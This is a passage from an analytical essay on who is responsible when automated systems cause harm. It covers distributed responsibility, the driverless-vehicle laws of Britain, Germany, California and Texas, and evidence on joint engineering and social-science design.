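Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, argue that responsibility arises within the whole arrangement of people, organisations and technology. They doubt that it can be divided among separate parties, as Nyholm, juries and Awad's participants all try to do. They write about healthcare and draw partly on Rammert.

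Their example is Noah, a boy who began washing his hands carefully during the COVID-19 pandemic and later could not stop. His story is a composite based on two research projects. His therapists offer him a wristband that measures his heart rate and the electrical conductance of his skin, and alerts him when he is becoming stressed. He can then use what he has learnt in therapy to resist the urge to wash.

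If the wristband gives bad advice, the cause could be a poor sensor, limited data about children, the therapists' choice of treatment or the family's response. Noah might also start to avoid every situation that sets off an alert, which could make his anxiety worse. None of the people involved controls the others, and the therapists only partly understand how the device processes its data.

This describes well how such harm can develop, and it also applies to cars. In Tempe, the delayed braking, the missing second employee and the phone were much more dangerous together than separately, which an investigator looking for a single culprit would have missed.

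We may still be able to assign responsibility for the parts of a shared action. Kropp and Renner themselves write that certain people authorise the use of AI, "and none of those actors is AI itself". They regard the organisation's decision to introduce a system as the decisive moment. A hospital manager who approved a wristband that nobody had tested on children would have to answer for that approval, even if she could not have predicted what happened to Noah.

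#### When everyone is responsible

Kropp and Renner accept that the most obvious danger of their view is that therapists, technicians and families may each assume someone else is taking responsibility. In response, they propose seven guidelines, which include keeping designs open to revision, continually checking data and models, and making sure that people can still act without the device. These aims are sensible, but the guidelines don't specify who has to carry them out, and Kropp and Renner say they are not offering a definitive answer on how to organise responsibility.

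A simple calculation shows why that matters. Suppose three people could each report a fault. If each does so 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three miss it only once in 1,000 times. If each expects the others to act and reports it only 20 per cent of the time, the chance that nobody does is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51 per cent

Three people who loosely share a duty can be much less reliable than one person who knows it is hers alone. Something like this may have happened at Uber, between the safety driver and the supervisors who seldom checked on her.

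The worry is strongest for responsibility before an accident, when somebody has to act. Kropp and Renner distinguish this from accountability, which means answering for what has already happened. After a crash, several people can each be fully answerable for their own decisions, and a driver's carelessness doesn't make an engineer's mistake less serious. Shares of compensation, however, have to add up to 100 per cent. In *Benavides*, Tesla was liable to compensate for only a third of the losses, so victims in a similar case could go without full compensation if the driver had little money or insurance.

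Specific people can thus still be held responsible for a shared action, provided that each duty is assigned to someone beforehand. A company could name the person who approves a software release, the one who checks whether safety drivers are alert, and the one who can take cars off the road. Each also needs enough time, information and authority to do the job, because an employee who is named on the form but can't stop a release would be another moral crumple zone.

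## How do road traffic laws divide the duties?

Companies may not assign duties clearly before an accident, so lawmakers in several countries have begun to assign some of them by law.

Suppose a driverless taxi with a passenger in the back runs a red light, knocks down a cyclist and stops across the junction, blocking an ambulance. The laws that apply in London, Hamburg, San Francisco and Austin differ on who had to make sure the car obeyed the law, who had to watch it, who has to clear the road, who pays the cyclist and whom the authorities can punish.

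### Britain's three roles

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* followed a four-year review by the official law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland. It lets the transport secretary authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally while nobody monitors it "with a view to immediate intervention". A Level 2 car fails this test because its driver has to watch the road. A taxi would also fail if it needed a remote employee to watch it constantly, ready to brake. The test applies to particular places and conditions, so a car could pass on motorways but fail in central London.

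#### The company that answers for the driving

Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for how the vehicle drives. The company must have a good reputation and sound finances, and its name goes on a public register.

When the taxi runs the red light, it commits a "traffic infraction", an act that would have been an offence, or led to a penalty charge, if a person had been in control. The government can then fine the company, order it to prevent similar infractions, or suspend the authorisation. It can also make the company compensate other road users for loss, damage and "inconvenience or annoyance".

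Officials have to assume that nothing can be proved about the imaginary driver's state of mind, so they can act on the red-light violation without establishing intent. This avoids much of the problem Matthias raised, because the company is answerable even if it could not have predicted what its software would do.

#### The user-in-charge

Some cars will drive themselves for only part of a trip. While the system is on, a person who is in a position to drive but isn't driving is called the "user-in-charge" and can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives.

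The user-in-charge keeps the driver's other duties. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* list insurance, roadworthiness, secure loads and children's seatbelts among them. The user-in-charge also has to stay awake, sober enough to drive and off their phone.

The car may demand that its user take over within a set time. If she doesn't, she loses her immunity when the time runs out. But the car must still deal safely with her failure to respond, and if it doesn't, she is not liable for an offence that results. If the car has already put her in a hopeless position when she takes over, she remains immune as long as she then drives as well as a careful and competent driver could. These rules give her strong protection against becoming a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for the machine's failures.

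The Act requires the warning to be "long enough" but leaves the details to regulations. The takeover experiments suggest that "long enough" will be hard to define.

#### The licensed operator

The taxi in the example has no user-in-charge, so it needs a licensed operator as well as a self-driving entity. The operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. The Department for Transport compares the role in some respects to running a bus company, since the operator has to know where its vehicles are, maintain them and insure them. The operator would also have to deal with the blocked ambulance, but the Act doesn't specify how quickly, or how many cars one employee may look after.

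The software company and the operator may blame each other. For example, the software company might blame the operator if a remote assistant wrongly told a car to pass a school bus. Under the Act, the software company avoids a fine for the infraction only if the operator's breach of its licensing duties "wholly" caused it. This will often be hard to show, because the software followed the bad advice.

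#### Who pays and who can go to prison

An older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers the cyclist's compensation. Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026) treats this act as the other main part of the British system. The insurer of a car that was driving itself pays the victim first, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer.

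The 2024 Act's main criminal penalties for companies are for withholding safety information from the government or giving it false safety information. Individuals can face up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if the information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. Senior managers who agreed to the deception are also guilty, as is the manager the company nominated to be responsible for the information, unless she can prove she took all reasonable precautions. After the crash in Tempe, by contrast, prosecutors charged only the safety driver.

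The government can also order a company to make its staff available for interview, by video if necessary, even staff with no other connection to Britain. That would cover remote assistants overseas. Using a driverless car without a licensed operator is a separate offence, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if the car kills someone.

#### How much of this is in force

Very little of this applied in late 2026. The government can't authorise any vehicle until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. A consultation on the draft closed on 9 September, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* puts full implementation in the second half of 2027.

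Permits for driverless passenger services have been available since 15 May 2026. From 7 January 2027, companies may not market a car as "self-driving" or "driverless" unless the government has officially recognised it as such.

Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September without using the new permits. As Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, the companies licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles. A licensed driver therefore has to sit at the wheel and is legally responsible throughout, even while the software drives. This is the same kind of supervision that failed in Tempe. The drivers were still there on 1 November, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026).

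### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany has allowed Level 4 vehicles in approved areas since 2021. Its law gives duties to the manufacturer, the keeper (the person or company that runs the vehicle, usually its owner) and the "technical supervisor", who must be a human.

The technical supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle constantly but must be able to switch off its driving system and approve manoeuvres. Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane, and the taxi could get past only by crossing a solid white line. The taxi proposes the manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. She may approve it if it is safe. If a manoeuvre would endanger people, the vehicle must refuse it and put itself in a minimal risk condition instead. German law requires the kind of check that Waymo says it has voluntarily built into its software.

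If the taxi runs a red light without sending the supervisor any signal, she has probably done nothing wrong. The manufacturer should have built a vehicle that obeys traffic rules by itself. Once the taxi stops in a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the passengers immediately and take whatever steps road safety requires.

The keeper is liable to the cyclist even if not at fault, and the keeper's compulsory insurance pays. A claim against the supervisor personally would require proof that she was at fault. The Bundestag's research service, which advises members of the German parliament, treats the supervisor as a new party who can be liable.

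Germany is stricter than Britain with the user of a Level 3 car. Whoever switches the system on is still legally the driver. She is allowed to turn her attention away from the road but has to stay alert enough to take over, and after an accident she may have to show that she was not at fault. The car records whether the person or the system was driving, which should help to settle disputes over fault.

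#### Can a private person be a keeper?

Germany's law suits a taxi fleet reasonably well but not a family car, because the keeper has to maintain the vehicle, have it checked regularly and make sure that someone performs the technical supervisor's duties. Kleemann and Arzt (2021), in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, object that someone who wants a car for private use could hardly do all this. The government seems to have agreed, because the bill it sent to the Bundestag assumed that private citizens would not be keepers of such vehicles in the foreseeable future.

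Companies find some of the duties excessive too. In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), Bitkom, the German digital industry's lobby group, opposes a full inspection every 90 days and a compulsory test drive in the pre-departure check, because the vehicles continuously diagnose their own faults. This is a fair argument against the fixed interval, but diagnostic systems can also fail unnoticed, as Bainbridge pointed out about alarms.

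#### Remote driving

Germany regulates remote driving under a separate ordinance, which took effect on 1 December 2025 for a five-year trial. A person who steers a car from a control centre is legally its driver and must obey traffic law like a driver inside the car. The technical supervisor is not a driver, because she approves manoeuvres that the vehicle then carries out itself. German law thus attaches legal consequences to a distinction close to the one SAE International draws between remote driving and remote assistance.

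### What the United Nations regulation asks of makers

Britain and Germany apply vehicle standards from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, as do many countries outside Europe. These standards let a manufacturer have a vehicle approved once and sell it in several markets. In June 2026 the commission's vehicle forum adopted common rules for automated driving systems. GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations, lists the regulation as number 185, covering cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles.

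Countries have six months to object to a new regulation, so it could not take effect before late December 2026.

The regulation relies less on pass-or-fail tests than earlier vehicle standards did. A manufacturer has to run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and reducing risks from the first design until the last vehicle leaves the road. According to UN News (2026), auditors check this system, and the manufacturer has to show that its simulations and other test environments are credible. It also presents a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough, and keeps monitoring vehicles after it sells them.

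The January draft set the standard at no less than "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. A safety case suits this standard because no fixed set of tests could cover everything that happens on a road. But officials then depend heavily on evidence the manufacturer selects, so penalties for withholding information, like Britain's, matter more.

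The regulation requires much less of operators. Manufacturers must give users clear guidance on how the system works and its limits, but national law still determines who must hold a licence, answer an ambulance crew or compensate a cyclist. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules but called on regulators to keep responsibility and liability clear.

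A parallel technical regulation is meant for countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States. It takes effect in each country only after that country's own rulemaking, according to the law firm Sidley in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

### The United States

In the United States, federal law covers the vehicle, so NHTSA sets safety standards and can require recalls. The states license drivers, write traffic rules and largely decide who pays after a crash. This division is awkward for a driverless taxi because the vehicle is also the driver.

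#### California

In September 2025 police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, stopped a Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because the car had no driver. Since 1 July 2026 officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company. The company must respond within 72 hours, according to the law firm Covington in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

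A notice serves mainly as evidence for the Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or suspend the company's permit. The notice itself carries no fine, but a restriction or suspension can hurt the company far more than a traffic ticket, as Waymo found when the department took its cars off the freeways.

The department's new rules, announced in April 2026, also require companies to report collisions, driving system failures and vehicles that get stuck. Regulators should therefore learn about an episode like the San Francisco blackout without relying on the city's emergency dispatchers. A company must answer emergency workers' calls within 30 seconds, and if officials electronically mark an area as closed, it has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it.

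The rules also cover remote staff. A hearing paper from the California State Assembly lists remote operation and emergency response among the main areas that the department updated. The company is responsible for its remote staff because it holds the permit.

In California, a company has to test its autonomous vehicles with a safety driver and then without one before it can carry the public. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* gives a minimum of 50,000 test miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy vehicles at each stage. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every road death, so tests of that length provide almost no evidence about fatal crashes. Most of that evidence will need to come from the safety case that the company also has to submit.

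California has no equivalent of Britain's rule that the insurer pays first. The company has to show that it can cover $5 million in damages, but the cyclist may still have to prove that somebody was at fault or that the car was defective.

#### Texas

A law Texas passed in 2025 takes the unusual approach of making an automated driving system itself the vehicle's "operator" while the system is engaged, including when police assess whether the vehicle obeyed traffic law. A program can't pay a fine or appear in court, so the law also gives a role to the vehicle's owner or, for a commercial service, the company that holds the state's authorisation.

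Companies operating automated vehicles commercially in Texas have needed authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) since 28 May 2026 (TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*). A company has to declare, among other things, that its vehicles can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition if the driving system fails. It must also give emergency workers a plan for dealing with its vehicles. The department can restrict or withdraw the authorisation, and in June it opened an online process for the public to report serious safety concerns (TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026)).

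Texas requires much less evidence in advance than California and relies more on acting after something goes wrong. It also bars cities from making their own rules for automated vehicles. This helps explain why the Austin school district could only ask Waymo to keep its cars away while children were travelling to school.

#### Congress

Congress has debated a national law since at least 2017, when the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which never got through the Senate. A new bill with the same name was before a House committee in early 2026. It would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case and would limit the states' power to regulate how automated vehicles perform.

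A single national standard would spare companies from meeting 50 states' rules, but it could weaken California's rules before anyone knows whether they work better than Texas's. Vehicle safety standards alone would also leave open how remote assistants should qualify for their work, one of the main concerns of Senator Markey's office.

### Duties that nobody clearly has

Besides driving, a taxi driver may help a passenger with a wheelchair, notice that someone is ill or intervene when one passenger threatens another. The London Assembly's transport committee reported in *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) that it had heard no convincing plan for protecting passengers during an assault or a medical emergency. The vehicles on trial in London also could not take wheelchairs.

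These duties are easy to overlook because the laws begin with the driving task and then assign the rest. Germany's rule that the supervisor must contact passengers partly covers them, but it applies only after the vehicle has put itself in a minimal risk condition. It would not apply to an assault in a taxi that is driving normally.

There is also disagreement about who should decide whether a city gets driverless taxis. In London, the government grants the permit, but Transport for London, the city's transport authority, has to consent. The London Assembly committee wants Transport for London to issue and withdraw the permits itself and to limit fleet sizes. The case for this is good, since the city has to manage the traffic when cars get stuck. But a company could reasonably object that different rules in every city could keep a safe service off the road.

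### Fixed roles or case-by-case fault?

British law sets most of the roles in advance, while American courts decide much of the responsibility after a crash by examining what each party did. When roles are set in advance, companies know their duties in time to carry them out, and victims and regulators know whom to approach. Deciding afterwards can be slow, as in *Benavides v. Tesla*, where the jury reached its verdict more than six years after the crash.

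Fixed roles can also be unfair. Britain's user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for the car's driving even if she sees a child in the road, has time to brake and does nothing. A jury allowed to consider the facts would probably blame her. But an exception for people who notice a danger would lead prosecutors to ask whether she should have noticed it, and users would soon be expected to watch the road again. Since people are poor at that kind of watching, immunity seems better, at least for a system that meets the self-driving test.

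Courts have an advantage when the legal roles do not match what happened, because a jury can consider a misleading product name or a missing camera that legislators may not have thought to regulate. The British system keeps some of this flexibility for compensation. The insurer pays the cyclist promptly and can argue with the manufacturer later, so a court can still determine who was at fault.

The table gives the answers for the taxi at the junction. Britain's column describes the system planned for 2027.

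| Question | Britain | Germany | California | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must ensure lawful driving? | Self-driving entity | Manufacturer, through the vehicle's design | Company with the permit | Driving system is the "operator", with a company or owner behind it |
| Who must watch? | Licensed operator, but not constantly | Technical supervisor, when the vehicle signals | Company with the permit | No separate role |
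| Who deals with the blocked ambulance? | Licensed operator | Technical supervisor | Company, which must answer calls within 30 seconds | Company, under its emergency plan |
| Who pays the cyclist? | Insurer first | Keeper's insurer, without proof of fault | Whoever is liable in court | Whoever is liable in court |
| Who can be punished? | Both companies, and managers who hide safety information | Anyone who breaches their own duties | Company, mainly through its permit | Company, mainly through its authorisation |

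## Should engineers and social scientists design these systems together?

A duty that the law has overlooked, such as helping a passenger with a wheelchair, is hard to add once a company has built its vehicles and control centre. Some sociologists therefore want engineers and social scientists to design the whole arrangement together and decide much earlier who does what.

### The argument for joint design

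The argument has five steps:

1. The behaviour of a mixed system depends on how its human and technical parts are joined.
2. If engineers build the technical part first and fit people in afterwards, people get whatever work is left over, so nobody has really chosen the division of control.
3. Designers should therefore allot activities to people, machines and programs from the start.
4. To do this well, they need to know what machines can do and how people work together.
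5. Engineers mostly have the first kind of knowledge and social scientists the second, so they should design the system together.

Rammert made the central claim in 2002, when European manufacturers were moving from self-contained fighter aircraft to networks of aircraft, satellites and ground stations. He argued that nobody could build such a network efficiently and safely by designing a purely technical system first and adjusting it to people afterwards. Cockpit designers had long planned for the pilot and the machine together, and he thought designers now had to do the same for whole networks.

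In his 2008 paper, Rammert faults the division between academic disciplines. Social scientists study the motives of pilots and ticket sellers, and engineers study the aircraft, but neither group studies both. He also points out that designers already borrow ideas from social science. Programmers of software agents, for example, use the concepts of trust and contract.

The first two steps of the argument are convincing, and Bainbridge's plant operators are an example of the second. The last step is weaker, because a design that needs two kinds of knowledge doesn't necessarily need two professions. An engineer can learn a good deal by spending a week with remote assistants, and the assistants can describe their work to the engineers themselves. It may also be too early to divide up activities at the start of a project, when nobody knows what the software will do well. Joint design therefore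 makes more sense if the division of work is revised throughout the project than if it is fixed on the first day.

### The coal-mining studies

The idea predates Rammert's work. He credits the Tavistock Institute in London with trying to fit technical and social systems of work to each other. The institute's best-known study is *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting* (1951), by Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth, a former miner.

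Before mechanisation, British miners often worked in pairs or small groups that did the whole job, from cutting the coal to loading it. The longwall method used machines along a much longer coalface, and managers divided the work among about 40 men on three shifts, each doing one part. If the first shift cut badly, the men who loaded the coal many hours later had to cope with the result, although they hardly ever met the cutters. Trist and Bamforth linked this arrangement to low output, absence and quarrels over blame.

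The machines allowed other ways of dividing the work. In *Organizational Choice* (1963), Trist and colleagues compared two groups in the Durham coalfield that used the same equipment in the same seam. One kept the divided jobs, while men in the other exchanged tasks, carried on wherever the previous shift had stopped and shared their pay. The group with divided jobs produced 78 per cent of what its coalface could have yielded, and its men missed 20 per cent of their shifts. The other group produced 95 per cent and missed about 8 per cent of shifts.

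This is good evidence for the first step of the argument, though it comes from only two groups, and the men who shared tasks may have got on better to begin with. It is weaker evidence for the last step, because miners and local managers had largely worked out the better arrangement themselves before the researchers described and measured it. A company that wants to know how people will work with a machine might do better to start with the people who will operate it.

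### Sociology in software

Germany later funded the kind of collaboration Rammert wanted. *Socionics* (Malsch and Schulz-Schaeffer, 2007) describes a programme that used sociology as a source of ideas for multi-agent systems, in which many software agents cooperate, compete or bargain.

The German research foundation funded the programme for six years, and the first projects began in October 1999. Sociologists and computer scientists had to apply in pairs and share responsibility for their project. More than 20 pairs applied, and six received funding. Rammert was one of the programme's four founders.

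One project gave software agents a way to decide whom to trust. In a simulation, 30 customers assigned tasks to 90 providers, some of whom cheated. The sociologists distinguished an agent's "image", which comes from personal experience and a few acquaintances, from its "prestige", which an impartial agency calculates from many agents' experiences. Prestige worked only slightly better than image for dealing with cheats, perhaps because the group was so small. It worked much better when providers had to choose reliable subcontractors.

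The sociologists benefited too. According to Malsch and Schulz-Schaeffer, in all the projects, programming a theory forced its supporters to define their terms precisely, which could expose gaps and contradictions.

#### Swapping hospital shifts

The INKA project, which Rammert helped to run, also included people in the system. In *Construction and Evaluation of Social Agents in Hybrid Settings*, Meister, Schröter and colleagues (2007) chose the task of swapping shifts, which hospital staff constantly have to do when the official rota clashes with their private lives.

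The sociologists constructed six social types from studies of real workplaces. The "family type", for example, rarely compromises and prefers early or night shifts, while the "pleasure type" likes late ones. The computer scientists turned these descriptions into numbers that determined which shift an agent tried to exchange, whom it approached and which offers it accepted. Each agent also recorded whether earlier negotiations with a partner, or with others of the same type, had succeeded.

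Hospital employees then played the same types in a laboratory and bargained through a screen. They didn't know whether they were dealing with a person or a program. The programmers had to slow the agents down, because responding too quickly would have revealed that they were programs.

Meister and colleagues scored each group from 0 to 10. Satisfaction measured how many of their wishes for free time the participants fulfilled, and frustration measured how many negotiations failed:

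score = 0.8 × satisfaction + 0.2 × (10 − frustration)

A group with a satisfaction of 8 and a frustration of 3 would therefore score 7.8. These were the average results:

| Social types in the group | Programs only | People and programs | People only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 5.22 | 7.20 | 8.53 |
| A few types | 6.80 | 8.02 | 8.45 |
| A few types, with an outsider | 6.87 | 8.19 | 8.29 |
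| All six types | 7.54 | 8.27 | 8.20 |
| Average of all runs | 6.59 | 7.94 | 8.37 |

The researchers expected diverse groups to do better, because people who want different shifts have more to trade. Groups that included programs did, but all-human groups did slightly worse when all six types were present. The researchers also expected the mix of types to matter more than which types were in it, but the results contradicted this. Groups that included the "team type" averaged 7.94, compared with 7.02 for those with the "uncooperative type".

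Meister and colleagues had expected mixed groups of people and software agents to do best, but people did better without the agents. The researchers suggest that people interpreted their roles flexibly, waited for promising offers and learned from one run to the next. The agents could do none of this, and they had also lost their speed advantage.

These results are tentative because there were few runs with people only, some participants did not stick to their roles, and identical groups could score quite differently. The low average for programs still gives designers a reason to test mixed systems with people in them. A company that simulated only its software could easily misjudge how it would perform alongside remote assistants or other drivers.

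INKA doesn't show that joint design produces better systems, because nobody compared its agents with a version that computer scientists had designed alone. It also didn't lead to a product. Malsch and Schulz-Schaeffer write that hospitals were unlikely to use such a system in the foreseeable future, "if ever", and that the project had never aimed to sell one.

### Field studies of automated driving

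Other social scientists have observed engineers at work on automated vehicles. Their studies contain more practical design suggestions but are not examples of joint design.

#### A delivery vehicle in Bern

LOXO, a Swiss start-up, tests an automated delivery vehicle in the centre of Bern with the parcel company Planzer. In *Breaking Ground*, Mlynář, Nanchen and Ehrenzeller report on visits in June and October 2024, when they filmed the work and rode in the vehicle. Throughout the October test, a co-founder in the vehicle stayed on the phone to a developer in Fribourg, for more than 40 minutes.

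The developer was trying out remote driving, which LOXO calls teleoperation. The co-founder said it was "a bit scary", because the vehicle can seem to be going 15 to 20 kilometres an hour faster than it is. The developer was a skilled remote driver, but he had driven this vehicle on this road only once before and did not yet feel confident. LOXO intends remote driving mainly for vehicles that have stopped or are moving slowly.

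On a second trip, another developer tested software that continuously adjusts the vehicle's speed to its surroundings instead of following fixed rules. He could collect the data he needed whether a person or the software was driving.

A designer could respond to the first test by displaying the true speed prominently, keeping remote driving slow and requiring practice on each route. During the test, the two men could ask each other by phone what was happening, but the remote driver of an empty vehicle would have nobody to ask. The designer would have to find out what the men told each other and supply that information another way.

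These are early findings, and Mlynář and colleagues do not report that LOXO changed anything because of them. The co-founder and the developer described the problem with speed themselves, so the study is better evidence that engineers' experience is worth recording than that engineers needed a sociologist to discover the problem.

#### A research car in Berlin

In an earlier study, *Keeping Autonomous Driving Alive* (2020), Göde Both followed AutoNOMOS, a computer science project in Berlin led by the roboticist Raúl Rojas. The project tested a research car in city traffic and made demonstration videos.

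A video can make a car look self-sufficient because the people making the video choose what to film. Street tests are riskier. In traffic, Both argues, the car, its equipment and the people around it need constant care to keep working together. Researchers' stories about the future tend to hide this uncertainty.

A design team that took this seriously would count maintenance as part of the system from the start. It would record each time somebody cleaned a sensor, restarted a program or intervened on the road, then decide who would do that work in a commercial service. Otherwise a successful test could depend on a dozen researchers looking after the car, and no taxi company would pay for that many people per car.

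#### What self-driving cars depend on

Tennant and Stilgoe use the word "attachments" for everything an automated vehicle depends on, including people, objects, institutions and infrastructure. Some are inside the car, such as its sensors, others are on the road, such as painted lines, and many are out of sight. One person they interviewed described a team of 100 people in India who labelled sensor data for maps.

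Developers had three main ways of dealing with attachments:

- Some hoped to overcome them with more data and computing power, so that the world would not have to change.
- Some accepted them as limits and planned to launch in one place at a time.
- Some wanted to simplify the surroundings, for example with separate cycle lanes or traffic lights that communicate with cars.

Several interviewees doubted that more data would ever be enough. Driverless taxis have since spread much further than the most sceptical of them expected, but the cars still depend on people and infrastructure around them, as the San Francisco blackout showed.

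Tennant and Stilgoe found that developers tended to get the technology working first and think about the rest later, the habit Rammert objects to. Investors can encourage this habit. When the head of one start-up chose to begin with motorways because they are more predictable, investors took this as an admission that his engineers weren't good enough.

A team could start instead with a list of attachments and note who provides each one, who pays for it and what the car does without it. If the cars need clear road markings, for instance, the company should find out how often the city repaints them before choosing routes. The company would also have to ask whether the city agreed to be part of the system.

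### Has joint design improved a product?

The clearest example of social research changing a design comes from air traffic control. In the early 1990s, sociologists and computer scientists at Lancaster University worked together on a new display for controllers, who then kept a paper strip for each flight in a rack. The sociologists watched controllers at work and noticed that placing each strip by hand made them look at it, which helped them spot conflicts between flights. The programmers therefore left the sorting to the controllers in their prototype, although software could easily have done it.

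Joint design is meant to produce decisions like this one, because a technically obvious improvement might have made controllers less aware of the traffic. The system was a prototype, so it can't show whether the decision made any flight safer.

Erik Fisher, who studies science policy, has tested a more direct method. He spent long periods in an engineering laboratory in Colorado and regularly asked the researchers what they were deciding, what alternatives they had and whom the result might affect. From 2009 his programme, Socio-Technical Integration Research, placed other social researchers in about 20 laboratories. Participants reported that the conversations led some scientists to change their experiments or handle materials and waste more safely. These reports are encouraging, but they come mostly from people who took part, and a method that worked in a nanotechnology laboratory may not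 work in a taxi company with a launch date to meet.

Airlines offer more evidence about safety, though it concerns training. After a series of accidents in the 1970s, psychologists helped airlines teach crews to share information and question a captain's decisions. Reviews by the psychologist Eduardo Salas and colleagues found that this training usually changed pilots' attitudes and often their behaviour. The reviews could not establish how much it reduced accidents, because accidents are rare and have many causes.

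Car companies also employ social scientists. Tennant and Stilgoe quote Melissa Cefkin, an anthropologist who worked at Nissan and then at Waymo. She argues that autonomy lies in the relationships between people and objects, so designers should plan for them. Hiring an anthropologist suggests that a company sees some value in this approach, but it doesn't show how often her advice changed a car's design.

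The evidence that joint design makes automated vehicles safer is thin. None of these studies compares a vehicle designed by a mixed team with one designed by engineers alone, and supporters of joint design have done much of the evaluation themselves, as Rammert did with INKA. There is better evidence that watching people work can reveal a problem while it is still easy to fix.

### Cost, vague advice and the power to decide

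Joint design takes time and money. Suppose it adds £300,000 to a project, and a late redesign would cost £2 million. If joint design cuts the chance of a redesign from 30 to 10 per cent, the expected saving is

0.2 × £2 million = £400,000

and the work pays for itself. If it cuts the chance only to 20 per cent, the saving is £200,000 and the company loses money. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real reduction for automated vehicles. A company can limit its risk by using joint design first where a mistake would be dangerous or hard to reverse.

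Delay is a more serious objection for a start-up that has to impress investors every few months. One developer told Tennant and Stilgoe that changing roads would take too much cooperation with public authorities for a company on a venture capital timetable. This explains why companies avoid such work but doesn't make it unnecessary, because a public authority has to deal with a taxi that blocks a fire engine whether or not the company has consulted it.

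Engineers also complain that social scientists give vague advice, and they have a point. Mlynář and colleagues call for technologies that "enhance human capabilities and foster user trust", which an engineer can neither build nor test. A rule that nobody may drive a vehicle remotely until they have practised on the same route ten times would be much more useful. INKA's sociologists showed they could be this specific when they had to express a "low willingness to compromise" as a number. But precise numbers can give a false impression of knowledge. INKA's designers rated an agent's interest in money or reputation at 20, 50 or 80, and no hospital survey could have justified exactly those values.

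Another danger is that companies will use social scientists to win acceptance for decisions they have already made. When Tennant and Stilgoe asked an engineer how safe a self-driving car should be, he replied, "I'm throwing the ball over to you", as if their job were to measure public opinion. Göde Both criticises studies of acceptance for assuming that driverless cars will work and spread. The growth of driverless taxis has weakened that criticism, but asking people whether they would accept a taxi service still doesn't reveal what they would change about it.

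The best protection is to involve social scientists before the company has chosen its vehicles, routes and staffing, and to let them publish unwelcome findings. Even then, they may hesitate to criticise a company that can end their access or their employment. Outside researchers have some of the same difficulty, because they need the managers' permission to observe a project.

A joint team also needs to settle who decides when the two professions disagree. The German programme made its pairs share responsibility, which suits research but could leave a company without a decision the week before a launch. One named person should probably make the final decision and record why she rejected any serious objection.

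Some choices shouldn't belong to either engineers or social scientists. A researcher told Tennant and Stilgoe that his job would be much easier if people agreed to cross only at zebra crossings. An engineer can estimate how much this would help the software, and a sociologist can find out whom it would inconvenience, but neither has any special right to impose it on a city. A mixed team therefore doesn't replace public decisions about how people may use the streets.

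### A blocked street, designed twice

Suppose a lorry stops to unload in a one-lane street and a driverless taxi pulls up behind it. If engineers design the response alone, they may begin with the software, programming the taxi to detect that it can't pass, wait 30 seconds and request a path from a remote assistant. If there is no path, the taxi stays where it is.

After the launch, the company finds out what it has left other people to handle. The assistant can't ask the lorry driver how long he will be, and the taxi can't reverse because cars have queued behind it. A fire crew that needs the street has to ring the general hotline. The company then adds a loudspeaker, new instructions for assistants and another phone number.

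In a joint design, a sociologist and an engineer might first spend some days watching blocked streets and talking to lorry drivers, fire crews and remote assistants. They could notice that a driver who has lowered his tail-lift and is carrying parcels usually leaves within two minutes. They would then allot each activity deliberately:

| Activity | Software first, people afterwards | Joint design |
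|---|---|---|
| Judging how long the lorry will stay | Assistant, from the camera picture | Software, from signs such as a lowered tail-lift, then the assistant, who can speak to the lorry driver |
| Keeping other taxis out of the street | Assistant, if she thinks of it | Software, as soon as the first taxi stops |
| Getting the taxi out | Assistant, if there is still room | Software leaves room in front, and the assistant chooses the way out |
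| Clearing the way for a fire engine | Whoever answers the hotline | Fire officer gives the order, and a named employee carries it out |

The two-minute observation could save assistants a lot of work. Suppose that of 100 blockages, 75 clear between 30 seconds and two minutes after the taxi arrives, and the other 25 last much longer. Under the first design, the taxis make 100 requests. If each takes a minute, assistants spend 100 minutes on them, and in 75 cases they can only tell the taxi to wait. If the taxis wait two minutes before asking, they make 25 requests, which take assistants 25 minutes.

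In exchange, passengers in the 25 longer blockages each wait an extra minute and a half for help, or 37.5 minutes in total. This delay may be worthwhile when assistants are busy, but not when an ambulance is stuck behind the taxi. The software should therefore alert an assistant immediately if it detects a siren.

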